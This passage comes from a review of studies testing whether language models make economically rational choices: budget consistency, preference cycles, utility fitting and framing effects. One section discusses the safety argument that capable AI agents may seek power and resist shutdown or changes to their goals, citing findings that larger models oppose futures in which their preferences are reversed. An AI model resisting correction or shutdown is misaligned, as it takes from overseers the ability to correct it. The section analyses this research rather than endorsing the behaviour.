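| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Risk | 0.953 | 0.853 | 0.841 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Social | 0.968 | 0.936 | 0.756 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | Risk | 0.980 | 0.902 | 0.739 |
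| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | Social | 0.994 | 0.916 | 0.889 |

A list of options still lowered the scores of the two small models, but no longer those of the two large ones. In both domains, the small models did even worse when they had to make all 25 decisions at once, although the difference was slight for Llama in the risk domain. Wang and colleagues suggest that a single prompt leaves less room to work through the tasks in sequence. They do not describe a test with inverted prices, so it is unclear whether larger models also overcame that weakness. In both arrangements, the models could see their earlier choices, whereas models' probabilities contradicted one another most when earlier answers were hidden.

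Wang and colleagues also assigned the models 14 personas that varied in gender, age, education, ethnicity and occupation. None of the 112 comparisons showed a significant effect on the consistency of the models' budget decisions, as measured by the CCEI. But in a second set of tasks, such as dividing $100 with a stranger, personas changed the models' choices in 36% of comparisons.

*Economic Rationality under Specialization* (Wen, 2025) reports the opposite. Wen gave o1-mini the role of a biotechnology expert or an economist, and gives average CCEI scores of 0.127 and 0.298. There are good reasons to doubt these figures. Wen's comparison table lists GPT's score in the original experiment as 0.873, but the baseline averages in that experiment were all above 0.99. In the original experiment, a point also never bought more than ten times as much of a good in one round as in another, so no rejected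 bundle could cost less than a tenth of the budget and no score could fall below 0.1. If Wen used the same range of prices, an average of 0.127 would mean that the biotechnology expert's choices were almost as contradictory as possible, which seems less likely than an error in the calculation.

All these budget tests involved only two goods. Chen and colleagues note that with two goods, checking pairs of purchases for direct contradictions is enough, because a longer circle cannot occur without one. Andrews argues that tests with more goods and more budgets would be more demanding, and that such data is much easier to collect from language models than from people.

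Other researchers have adapted the method to choices other than shopping. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) gave models the same moral survey many times, each time with a different but overlapping set of permitted answers, and calculated a CCEI from their responses. Such adaptations depend on treating a restriction in the prompt as a budget. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that results in this literature vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the domain.

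### Choosing from menus

A menu test offers a fixed set of items in different combinations, without prices or a budget to divide. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between assets described by their expected return and risk. The models ranked the assets consistently and almost always avoided an asset that was worse on both counts. All were risk-averse, but to different degrees, so models from different companies could choose different portfolios from the same menu.

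The strength of the models' preferences was less stable. Adding a third asset that was clearly worse than one of the original two could change how strongly a model preferred one original asset to the other. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding a third option does not change the relative preference between the first two. The ranking usually stayed the same, so the effect was visible in the models' choices only when the two assets were nearly tied.

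Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, tested two newer models, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, against a looser standard. GARP requires a single set of preferences, but a random utility model lets the chooser draw from any number of rankings at random each time, provided that the chance of drawing each ranking does not depend on the menu. This allows for harmless random variation in a language model's choices.

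The standard still rules out some behavior, such as choosing an option more often after another is added to the menu. Any ranking that puts an item first on the longer menu also puts it first on the shorter one. The full test checks whether any mixture of rankings could produce the observed choice frequencies. If none could, the size of the failure is the distance from those frequencies to the nearest ones that a mixture could produce. The calculation is difficult because even ten items have more than 3.6 million possible rankings. On the models' choices, existing methods had not finished after 24 hours, while Chang and colleagues' method took about two minutes.

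Both models failed the test because their choices did not fit any mixture of stable rankings, so random switching between preferences cannot explain the inconsistency. DeepSeek V4 Flash came significantly closer to passing than GPT-6 Luna. The distance from passing is measured in choice frequencies, not money, so it cannot be compared with a CCEI or used to estimate how much a user would lose by letting either model choose.

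## Do models' preferences run in circles?

An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A cannot rank the three options, and a money pump exploits this. Researchers look for such circles by having a model choose between two options at a time. The choices are harder to interpret than to collect, because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions.

### When a cycle is only noise

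One observed cycle is weak evidence against a stable ranking. Suppose a model ranks A above B and B above C, but picks the lower-ranked option of any pair one time in five. If a researcher asks about each pair once, the answers will form a cycle 16% of the time. The chance of A over B, B over C and C over A is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and the chance of the opposite cycle is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. A model that chooses at random produces a cycle 25% of the time.

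The usual remedy is to estimate how often the model picks each option and test those probabilities. P(A, B) is the probability that the model picks A over B. If P(A, B) and P(B, C) are both at least 0.5, weak stochastic transitivity requires P(A, C) to be at least 0.5 too, while strong stochastic transitivity requires P(A, C) to be at least as high as the higher of the other two.

A separate condition applies to a model that draws a ranking at random each time it chooses. If P(A, B) is 0.7 and P(B, C) is 0.9, at least 60% of its draws must put A above B and B above C, because 0.7 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.6. Those draws also put A above C, so P(A, C) must be at least 0.6. With the same two starting values, the three conditions compare as follows:

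| P(A, C) | Weak: at least 0.5 | Mixture of rankings: at least 0.6 | Strong: at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Met | Met | Met |
| 0.70 | Met | Met | Broken |
| 0.55 | Met | Broken | Broken |
| 0.40 | Broken | Broken | Broken |

Breaking the weak condition rules out a single ranking that the model follows at least half the time on every pair. Breaking the mixture condition rules out choices that follow rankings drawn at random from any set. Breaking the strong condition rules out a narrower set of accounts, in which each option has a score and the chance of picking one option over another depends only on the gap between their scores. The best known is the Bradley–Terry model, in which P(A, B) = e<sup>a</sup>/(e<sup>a</sup> + e<sup>b</sup>) for scores a and b. If A scores higher than B and B higher than C, the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so A must beat C at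 least as often as A beats B or B beats C.

A model's choices can meet the mixture condition but fail the weak condition, because random draws from several transitive rankings can produce majority choices that form a circle.

### Fewer cycles in larger models

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on gambles from experiments with people. One set of five gambles runs from a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00. People's preferences among such gambles can form a cycle because people choose the larger prize when comparing neighboring gambles, whose odds are similar, but give more weight to the odds when comparing the two ends of the set.

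The models chose between every pair in five such sets, in both orders, in six formats and with ten random seeds, making 60,000 choices in all. For each model, set and format, Song and colleagues compared a transitive account of the answers with an unrestricted one. Half of the 600 comparisons tested weak stochastic transitivity and half tested mixtures of rankings. Only 11 gave substantial evidence of a violation, ten of them against mixtures. All 11 came from chat or instruct versions rather than base versions, which had only learned to predict text, and seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of the 11 occurred when the prompt gave the odds as percentages and put a dollar sign before the prize.

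Passing this test does not show that a model has preferences. Song and colleagues pooled the two orders, so a model that always answered "Gamble 1" would choose each gamble in a pair exactly 50% of the time and pass.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a much wider range of options in *Utility Engineering*. Their 500 outcomes included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, usually ten times per prompt at temperature 1, and averaged over both orders of the outcomes. The main text gives the number of models as 23, but an appendix lists 33, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to GPT-4o. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so they asked about only some of them, using an algorithm that kept adding pairs that seemed close in value and whose outcomes had not come up often.

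They then drew random triples of outcomes and calculated the probability of a cycle. It fell sharply as models improved and was below 1% for the largest, compared with 25% for a coin-flipper. To see whether a utility function could describe the choices, they gave each outcome x a bell curve of possible utilities, with mean μ<sub>x</sub> and variance σ<sub>x</sub>². The probability of picking x over y is then

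P(x, y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. They fitted the means and variances to part of the data and predicted the rest, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models.

The fitted utilities also predicted other answers. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. They concluded that language models develop real value systems as they grow, and that some of these are disturbing. By their calculation, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

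### What a forced choice can hide

That last result depends on forcing the model to choose. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, had GPT-4o compare the value of lives in 11 countries, testing each pair three times in each order. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, GPT-4o favored some countries over others, as it had for Mazeika and colleagues. When the scale had a fifth point labelled "No preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

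This result casts doubt on the exchange rates between lives but not on the low rate of cycles, since a model that is indifferent between all options is still transitive. It also does not prove that GPT-4o values all lives equally. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model may deny favoring any country when asked outright, so "No preference" could be an answer it has learned to give. Khan and colleagues do show that a ranking from forced choices does not always predict what a model does when it has a neutral option.

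Forced choices also make it hard to tell indifference from bias. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a car or $3,000, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000. They argue that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A". They therefore averaged over the two orders, which turns such answers into an even split, and found that the utility functions fit better across a wide range of models. Their interpretation is plausible for close decisions like this one, but the procedure counts every choice that depends entirely on the order of the options as indifference rather than inconsistency.

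### Options that differ by degrees

A utility function that fits one list of options may not predict choices between new options. To test this in *Incoherent Values?*, Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) turned 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes into seven-step ladders. For example, "A human is happy for ten minutes" became the middle step of a ladder running from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense happiness of the person's life. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, and the researchers kept those whose steps GPT-5.5 could reliably put in the intended order.

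They compared every step with the same 30 fixed statements, ten times in each order, for a total of about 420,000 questions for each of 16 model configurations. If each step is better than the one below, a model should never be less likely to choose the higher step over a given statement. In an example from MINT Lab's *Incoherent Values?*, a short online summary of the study, the fixed statement is that one alligator is saved from death. GLM-4.5 Hybrid was less likely to choose the most intense happiness of a person's life over saving the alligator than it was to choose the next step down over saving the alligator.

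When the models compared two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But only 59.5% of the seven-point curves never fell. These are the percentages for the models that Ajavi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning:

| Model | Curves that never fall, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
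| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped every model except GLM-4.5 Hybrid. Larger models were not consistently better, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 in both columns. Ajavi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are and that coherence does not simply grow with capability.

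Their measure is much stricter than a count of cycles, however. Suppose a model picks the fourth step over a fixed statement 90% of the time and the fifth step only 80% of the time. The curve fails because it falls, but the model still prefers both steps to the statement, so its majority choices do not form a cycle. It violates strong stochastic transitivity but not weak. Only a fall from above 50% to below it produces a cycle, although MINT Lab describes every fall as one. A curve also has six chances to fall, and a single small fall is enough for it to fail. This largely explains how about 40% of curves can fail when Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in fewer than 1% of triples.

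The score can also make a model look better than it is. A curve that stays at zero all the way up the ladder never falls, so it passes even though the model's choices didn't respond to any improvement. The curves for Claude Opus 4.6 were notably flat. With reasoning on, it had the highest score but also the smallest share of curves with a statistically significant upward trend, 58%. Its first place may therefore partly reflect choices that did not respond to the ladder.

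The scores also varied by subject. When models answered without reasoning, an average of 68% of curves passed for ladders about life and species, compared with 40% for religion and 38% for personal freedom. Ajavi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data. The evidence is thin, because only one of the 100 ladders concerned religion and only three concerned personal freedom.

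### One ranking or several?

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked whether the inconsistencies could be noise around a single ranking. They tested seven open-weight models on four sets of 50 items. Given two items from a set, a model had to pick the funnier joke, the person to sacrifice to a runaway car, the larger city or the isotope with the longer half-life. They presented every pair in four wordings and both orders, and sampled each version repeatedly.

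The researchers measured how far the models' choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity and compared this with the shortfall expected from noise around a single set of scores. The observed shortfall was significantly larger in nearly every case. It remained significant for every model and task when the researchers held the wording and order fixed, so neither can fully explain it. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

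The same kind of inconsistency appeared in the questions about cities and isotopes, which have correct answers. DeepSeek-R1 14B seemed to treat Denver as the third-largest of the 50 cities in some answers and as the 41st in others. Circular choices can therefore come from confusion about facts as well as conflicting values.

Chawla and colleagues say their test rules out Mazeika and colleagues' utility functions, among other accounts. This claim is too strong, because Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome its own variance. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 8. The formula then gives P(A, B) = 0.84, P(B, C) = 0.63 and P(A, C) = 0.75. Strong stochastic transitivity requires P(A, C) to be at least 0.84, so these utilities violate it even though their means rank the options consistently. Choices that fit such utilities can never violate weak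 stochastic transitivity, because the option with the higher mean is always chosen at least half the time.

Chawla and colleagues explain the inconsistency by proposing that a model contains several consistent rankings and uses different ones on different occasions. They fitted mixtures of up to five Bradley–Terry rankings, allowing for some purely random choices, and tested the mixtures on pairs they had left out. In most cases the mixtures predicted these choices at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and the isotopes. But in nine of the 28 combinations of model and task, the best mixture consisted almost entirely of one ranking, so several hidden rankings cannot explain the inconsistency there. Even where the fit found several rankings, some may be responses to different wordings or orders, because each mixture was fitted to all the wordings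 and orders together.

Wasson and colleagues, who included all three researchers from the Llama study, tested the mixture idea directly in their study of moral values. They used short descriptions of someone violating one of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty and care for people's physical well-being. The researchers presented the 21 possible pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in two orders, which gave 12 sets of choices for each of five models, or 60 in all. First-token probabilities let them test each set separately.

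| Condition | Sets that met it, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| One ranking, followed at least 50% of the time on every pair | 36 |
| One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time on every pair | 8 |
| Some mixture of rankings | 13 |

GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, meeting the first condition in ten of its 12 sets and the second in six. The choices of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 never fitted a mixture of rankings. A model that answers almost every comparison consistently can still fail the mixture test if its answers vary on a single pair. If its answers always rate x worse than y and y worse than z, every ranking in the mixture must rate x worse than z. An even split between x and z then breaks the mixture condition, although one ranking still describes the majority choices.

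This test is also stricter than the others, because Wasson and colleagues counted any departure, however small, as a violation. Song and colleagues required substantial statistical evidence before they counted a violation, and Chawla and colleagues tested only whether several rankings predicted choices better than a single ranking did. Still, Wasson and colleagues' result agrees with Chang and colleagues' finding that no mixture of stable rankings could explain how GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash chose from menus.

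Averaging removed most of the inconsistency. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles, the averages for four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings. All four models ranked physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad, much as people do. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. The agreement between models may partly reflect the choice of examples, because human raters had judged the physical harms more severe than the disloyalty at every level.

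Averaging a model's choices over the two orders in which options are presented can make circular preferences look consistent. Suppose a model always picks x over y, y over z and z over x in one order, and makes the opposite three choices in the other. Both sets of choices are circular, but the average for each pair is 0.5, which satisfies the weak, strong and mixture conditions. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over the two orders. This cannot explain their low rate of cycles, since three evenly split pairs would give a 25% chance of one, but it does hide any choices that reversed with the order.

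### Must a capable agent maximize utility?

Some AI safety researchers have another reason to care about cycles. They argue that an agent that does not act as if it were maximizing expected utility will sometimes choose a course of action that is worse than another by its own standards, so others can exploit it. They expect highly capable agents to avoid such losses and therefore come to act like utility maximizers. Such agents may seek power and resources, which are useful for almost any goal, and may resist attempts to shut them down or change what they want.

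Mazeika and colleagues' results can look like early confirmation. Preference cycles became rarer as models grew, and larger models were more opposed to hypothetical futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. But the researchers say this does not show that current models actively resist such changes.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no theorem supports the argument's first step. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that agents who satisfy the four axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility, but their theorem is not about exploitation. The Dutch book theorem concerns sure losses, but it restricts only an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. Money-pump arguments are meant to connect preferences with losses, but they rely on assumptions that may be false. For example, Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness,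 the axiom that an agent can compare any two options.

Thornley therefore concentrates on completeness. An agent may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none after someone adds a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference, because an agent that is indifferent between two pots of $10 will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. An agent with preferential gaps cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility.

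A trader might try to exploit the gap. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar, and the trader offers the album in exchange. The agent has no preference between them, so it may accept. The trader then offers the egg alone for the album, and the agent may accept again. It would then have lost a dollar, though its preferences did not force it to make either trade. To prevent the loss, Thornley proposes that the agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it would refuse the egg alone.

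Thornley shows that this policy protects an agent from every money pump that exploits incomplete preferences. The agent also never has to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can reason backwards from the last one. The circular preferences that the experiments look for are not transitive, so the policy is no defense of them.

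One reply uses a premise of Gustafsson's money pumps, that only the options still open should matter at each step. The egg with the dollar is gone by the time of the second offer, so it should no longer affect the choice. Thornley can answer that the safety argument is about how advanced agents will behave, whatever rationality requires of them. An agent that can avoid losses by remembering which options it turned down has a good reason to remember them.

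One can also accept the policy and still expect something like utility maximization. An agent that swaps the egg and the dollar for the album, and then refuses the egg alone, has acted as if the album were at least as good as the egg and the dollar. Over a long series of trades, such choices could fill the gaps in its preferences one by one until it appeared to have a complete ranking. But that ranking would depend on the order of the offers, and a model that starts each conversation with no memory of the last would never build it up.

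A more modest defense gives up the theorem and predicts only that training might favor complete and transitive preferences, even if avoiding exploitation does not require them. Evidence for this would have to come from experiments, and forced choices are poorly suited to providing it because the model must always pick an option. Mazeika and colleagues take decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but an even split could mean either indifference or a gap in the model's preferences. To tell which, a researcher would have to improve one option slightly. If GPT-4o is indifferent between a car and $3,000, it should prefer $3,001 to the car, but the paper reports its answers only at $1,000, $3,000 and $10,000.

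Ajavi and colleagues' ladders could serve the same purpose. If a model splits evenly between a fixed statement and several steps in a row, but prefers each step to the one below, it has a gap in its preferences rather than being indifferent. Their test counts such a run of even splits as coherent.

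## Do models choose differently when the same options are described differently?

A test of invariance keeps the options the same and changes only how they are described. The best-known example is a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease threatens 600 people, and participants must choose between two programs to fight it. One group read the outcomes described as lives saved, and another read the same outcomes described as deaths.

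| | Sure program | Risky program | Chose the sure program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain wording | Saves 200 people | One-in-three chance of saving all 600, otherwise saves nobody | 72% |
| Loss wording | 400 people die | One-in-three chance that nobody dies, otherwise all 600 die | 22% |

If 400 of the 600 die, 200 survive, so both rows describe the same two programs. Let u(n) be the value of n survivors. In either row, the sure program is worth u(200) and the risky one is worth u(600)/3 + 2u(0)/3. Both programs save 200 people on average, so the expected number of survivors doesn't favor either one. A rational agent may prefer either program but has to prefer the same one in both rows.

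Tversky and Kahneman explained the switch with prospect theory. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and they tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and accept it when they stand to lose.

People may also read the numbers as minimums, so that "200 people will be saved" means at least 200 and "400 people will die" means at least 400. On that reading, the sure program saves 200 or more people in the first version and 200 or fewer in the second, so it makes sense to choose it only in the first. *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) cites experiments by David Mandel in which the framing effect largely disappeared once he took such readings into account. A change of wording therefore tests invariance only if both versions convey the same information.

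### Six models that answered directly

Binz and Schulz found a framing effect in GPT-3 in 2023. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested newer models on four problems. These involved an outbreak, a reserve fund of $600,000, 600 units of municipal equipment in the path of a storm, and 600 hectares threatened by a wildfire. In each problem, the safe option keeps a third for certain and the risky one keeps everything or nothing. Every problem had a gain version and a loss version, and each model answered each version 30 times in separate conversations, with the two options in random order.

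The researchers also tested whether further reading reduced the effect of the wording. In some runs, the model could first choose up to two, three or four of seven information cards to read, on subjects such as cost, timing and the worst case. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option under gain wording than under loss wording.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
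|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Without cards, all six models showed the human pattern of choosing the safe option more often under gain wording than under loss wording. GPT-4.1, for example, chose it every time under gain wording but only 38% of the time under loss wording.

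The smaller gaps with cards do not show that information removes framing effects. Most of the cards counted against the risky option, and the models usually opened the ones about reliability and the worst case. With cards, they chose the safe option at least 96% of the time under gain wording, so the gap could shrink only if they became more cautious under loss wording, as the cards gave them reason to. Chandramouli and Gernand acknowledge that the models may have been just as sensitive to the wording as they were without cards. The prompt's format also changed when cards were available, which could have affected the models' choices.

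Most of the remaining gap in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from the loss version of the outbreak problem, in which "400 people will die for certain". Without the outbreak problem, their gaps with cards were at most three points. The loss version is the closest to Tversky and Kahneman's original, which the models may have seen in training. It may also not be exactly equivalent to the gain version, which gives only the number saved. When there were no cards, paraphrasing the problems without switching between gains and losses moved the gap by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. A framing effect measured with one story in one wording is therefore a poor guide to a model's general behavior.

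Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the original four problems to 198 students. The students showed a gap of 19 points when they opened at most one card before deciding, and no clear gap when they opened more. These results are hard to compare with the models' because the students always saw the two gain problems first, the gain and loss problems covered different topics, and the students chose how many cards to open.

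### Gambles with a best answer

All six of those models answered without written reasoning. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared reasoning and conversational models on three pairs of gambles. Of the 20 models, seven were commercial, seven were open-weight and six were intermediate versions from the training of Olmo 3.

| First gamble | Second gamble | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
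| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 and $32.64 |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 and $3,500 |
| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 and $0.80 |

The models stood to win these amounts in half of the questions and to lose them in the other half. Ge and colleagues also reversed the order of the gambles and asked for the choice alone, with a one-sentence reason, or with a brief mathematical explanation. They asked each model each question ten times and gave the same gambles to 360 people.

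The models fell into two groups. The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all reasoning models, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that always picks the gamble with the higher average payoff. The order of the gambles made almost no difference. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 had correlations below 0.5, and the order often changed their answers. The open-weight models divided in the same way. When Ge and colleagues compared versions of one model, such as Qwen2.5-7B, the version trained for mathematical reasoning was far closer to the payoff-maximizing agent.

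The order test directly tests invariance, and the reasoning models passed it. The gain-loss test is different, because winning $5,000 and losing $5,000 are different outcomes, not different descriptions of the same outcome. Ge and colleagues count a model as consistent if its choice between two losses is the opposite of its choice between the matching gains. An agent that maximizes its average payoff passes, since it accepts an 80% chance of winning $5,000 and avoids an 80% chance of losing $5,000. The table shows how this measure classifies two other agents facing the second pair.

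| Agent | When winning | When losing | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes the average payoff | Gamble | Sure loss | Consistent |
| Follows prospect theory's typical pattern | Sure win | Gamble | Consistent |
| Always avoids risk | Sure win | Sure loss | Inconsistent |

An agent that always avoids risk can fail the test even if it satisfies every axiom of expected utility, while one that switches from caution to risk, as people typically do, gets full marks. This may help explain why people seemed much less affected by gain and loss framing than conversational models were, a result that surprised Ge and colleagues.

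The study therefore shows that reasoning models usually work out the average payoffs and choose the option with the higher one. Chandramouli and Gernand cite it in explaining why they tested no reasoning models, but it doesn't show what those models would do with the disease problem, where the averages are equal.

Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated odds with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs. They call the change in choices the description-history gap, after a similar gap in people who learn odds from experience. The choices of all seven commercial models became less like those of the payoff-maximizing agent. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 but large for the conversational models and most of the open-weight reasoning models.

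A list of past payoffs does not give the same information as the odds. If a gamble pays $7 one time in ten, about 12% of lists with 20 payoffs will contain no win, and even with 100 payoffs a reader cannot reliably tell a 33% chance from a 34% chance. A perfect reasoner would therefore sometimes choose differently when given a list instead of the odds. Many models came closer to the payoff-maximizing agent with 100 payoffs than with 20, as expected if missing information explains part of the gap. But missing information cannot explain why conversational models changed more than commercial reasoning models did, since both received the same kind of lists.

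### When the calculation ends in a tie

Payne wrote stories that each offer three options: half a point for certain, a 50% chance of one point, or a 25% chance of two points. All three are worth half a point on average, so comparing average payoffs gives no reason to prefer one. GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 (with and without its thinking mode) each answered every version 25 times.

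Payne scored the options from 0 (least risky) to 2 (most risky) and subtracted each model's average score in the gain version from its average in the loss version. A positive difference means that the model took more risk when facing a loss, as prospect theory predicts.

| Story | Average of five models | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | +1.67 | +1.40 to +1.84 |
| Border dispute | +0.43 | +0.24 to +0.64 |
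| Maritime crisis | +0.32 | +0.23 to +0.44 |
| Border dispute, in French | +0.19 | −0.16 to +0.45 |
| Business merger | −0.03 | −0.24 to +0.12 |
| Trade route | −0.04 | −0.36 to +0.08 |
| Career change | −0.51 | −0.60 to −0.37 |

The paper's abstract reports far larger effects in military scenarios than in civilian ones, but the sports story produced the largest effect by a wide margin. In the career story, every model took less risk when facing a loss, but all five models showed the predicted pattern in the two English-language stories about territory.

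The reasoning models, o3 and Claude with thinking, were no less affected than the others. In the military stories, o3 correctly calculated the average payoffs about 85% of the time, found that they were equal, and decided on other grounds. In one loss version, it sent forces to deter further incursions, and in a gain version, it negotiated because that carried no risk.

Those are reasonable grounds, because the versions describe different situations. In the gain version of the championship game, the score is tied with two minutes left, and the models chose the all-out attack 0.8% of the time. In the loss version, the coach's team is 15 points behind, and they chose it 85.6% of the time. A team that is about to lose has little reason to protect its position, although none of the stated payoffs could have closed a 15-point gap. The loss version of the career story mentions widespread layoffs,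 which are a good reason to take the guaranteed job. Payne's experiment shows how a story affects a model's willingness to take risks, but most of the differences need not be failures of invariance.

When Payne rewrote the problem in mathematical notation, the effect disappeared. Of 400 answers from GPT-4o and o3, 396 expressed indifference between the options, and when the models had to choose, they always took the certain payoff. Payne concludes that the bias comes from the language of the stories. But the notation also removed the stories' circumstances, including the 15-point deficit, so the test cannot separate their effect from that of the wording.

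### The same odds, different advice

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) changed only how the odds were stated. They wrote 240 scenarios about decisions in health, money, careers and legal rights, such as whether to adopt a treatment. The gain version of each scenario gave the chance of success, which was 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, and the loss version gave the chance of not succeeding. The model had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rate the risk from 1 to 5.

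The answer changed in 32.4% of the comparisons between gain and loss wording. These are the rates for the seven models:

| Model | Advice changed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% |

The answer switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63% of the comparisons. In 92% of all changes, loss wording made the answer more cautious, turning "uncertain" into "no" or "yes" into "uncertain". Loss wording also raised the average risk rating by 0.29 points, and by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20%.

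Randomness explains little of this. In a follow-up with three models and more conversational prompts, answers differed between gain and loss wording in 34.3% of comparisons, but between repeats of the same prompt in only 7.1%.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are both reasoning models, and Ge and colleagues found Gemini 2.5 Pro, among other models, almost immune to framing. The tasks explain much of the difference in results. Ge and colleagues' gambles stated every payoff, so a model could calculate which was better on average and reach the same answer from any wording. Whether to have a treatment with a 60% chance of working also depends on how much the patient would gain from success and lose from failure, which the scenarios mostly leave open. A model cannot work out those values by reasoning in writing, and it may weigh the possible failure more heavily when the prompt mentions it.

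The answer format matters too. The models in Ge and colleagues' study had to pick one of two gambles, while those in Zhang and colleagues' study could make their advice more or less cautious without reversing it. If only reversals counted, all seven models would seem almost unaffected by framing. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate also fell to 14.1% in the follow-up, which used only 32 scenarios, so its sensitivity depends partly on the prompt and the selection of questions.

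The two wordings are logically equivalent, but a user's choice between them could still hint at how they feel. Someone who asks about a 40% chance of failure may be more worried than someone who asks about a 60% chance of success, and a human adviser might reasonably respond with more caution. This would justify at most a small adjustment, since the user has not stated that worry.

Zhang and colleagues then stated the odds in a standard form that gives both the chance of success and the chance of failure. This cut the rate of changed advice from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the same as the variation between repeated answers. Telling the model to work out both numbers itself and rely on the underlying odds reduced the rate only to 22.8%. The standard form removes most of the difference between the prompts, so it can protect users even though the model remains sensitive to framing. Neither method shows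 which advice was better.

### "Should" and "should not"

Another way to restate a question is to negate it. We would expect someone who agrees that a person should rob a store to disagree that the person should not. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, gave 23 models 14 moral dilemmas and asked whether they agreed with a proposed decision. The decision was worded in four ways: someone should do something, they should not do it, a goal was worth pursuing if it required that action, or the goal was not worth pursuing if it did. Each model answered each form 30 times, which yielded 39,975 usable answers.

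Elkins and Chun classified each answer as supporting or opposing the action, so disagreeing with "should not" counted as support. They then subtracted the lowest rate of support across the four forms from the highest. The difference averaged 52 percentage points overall. American and Chinese commercial models both averaged 36 points, while small open-weight models averaged 81. The difference was zero for Gemini 3 Flash, 20 points for GPT-5.1 and 100 points for Olmo 3 7B Instruct.

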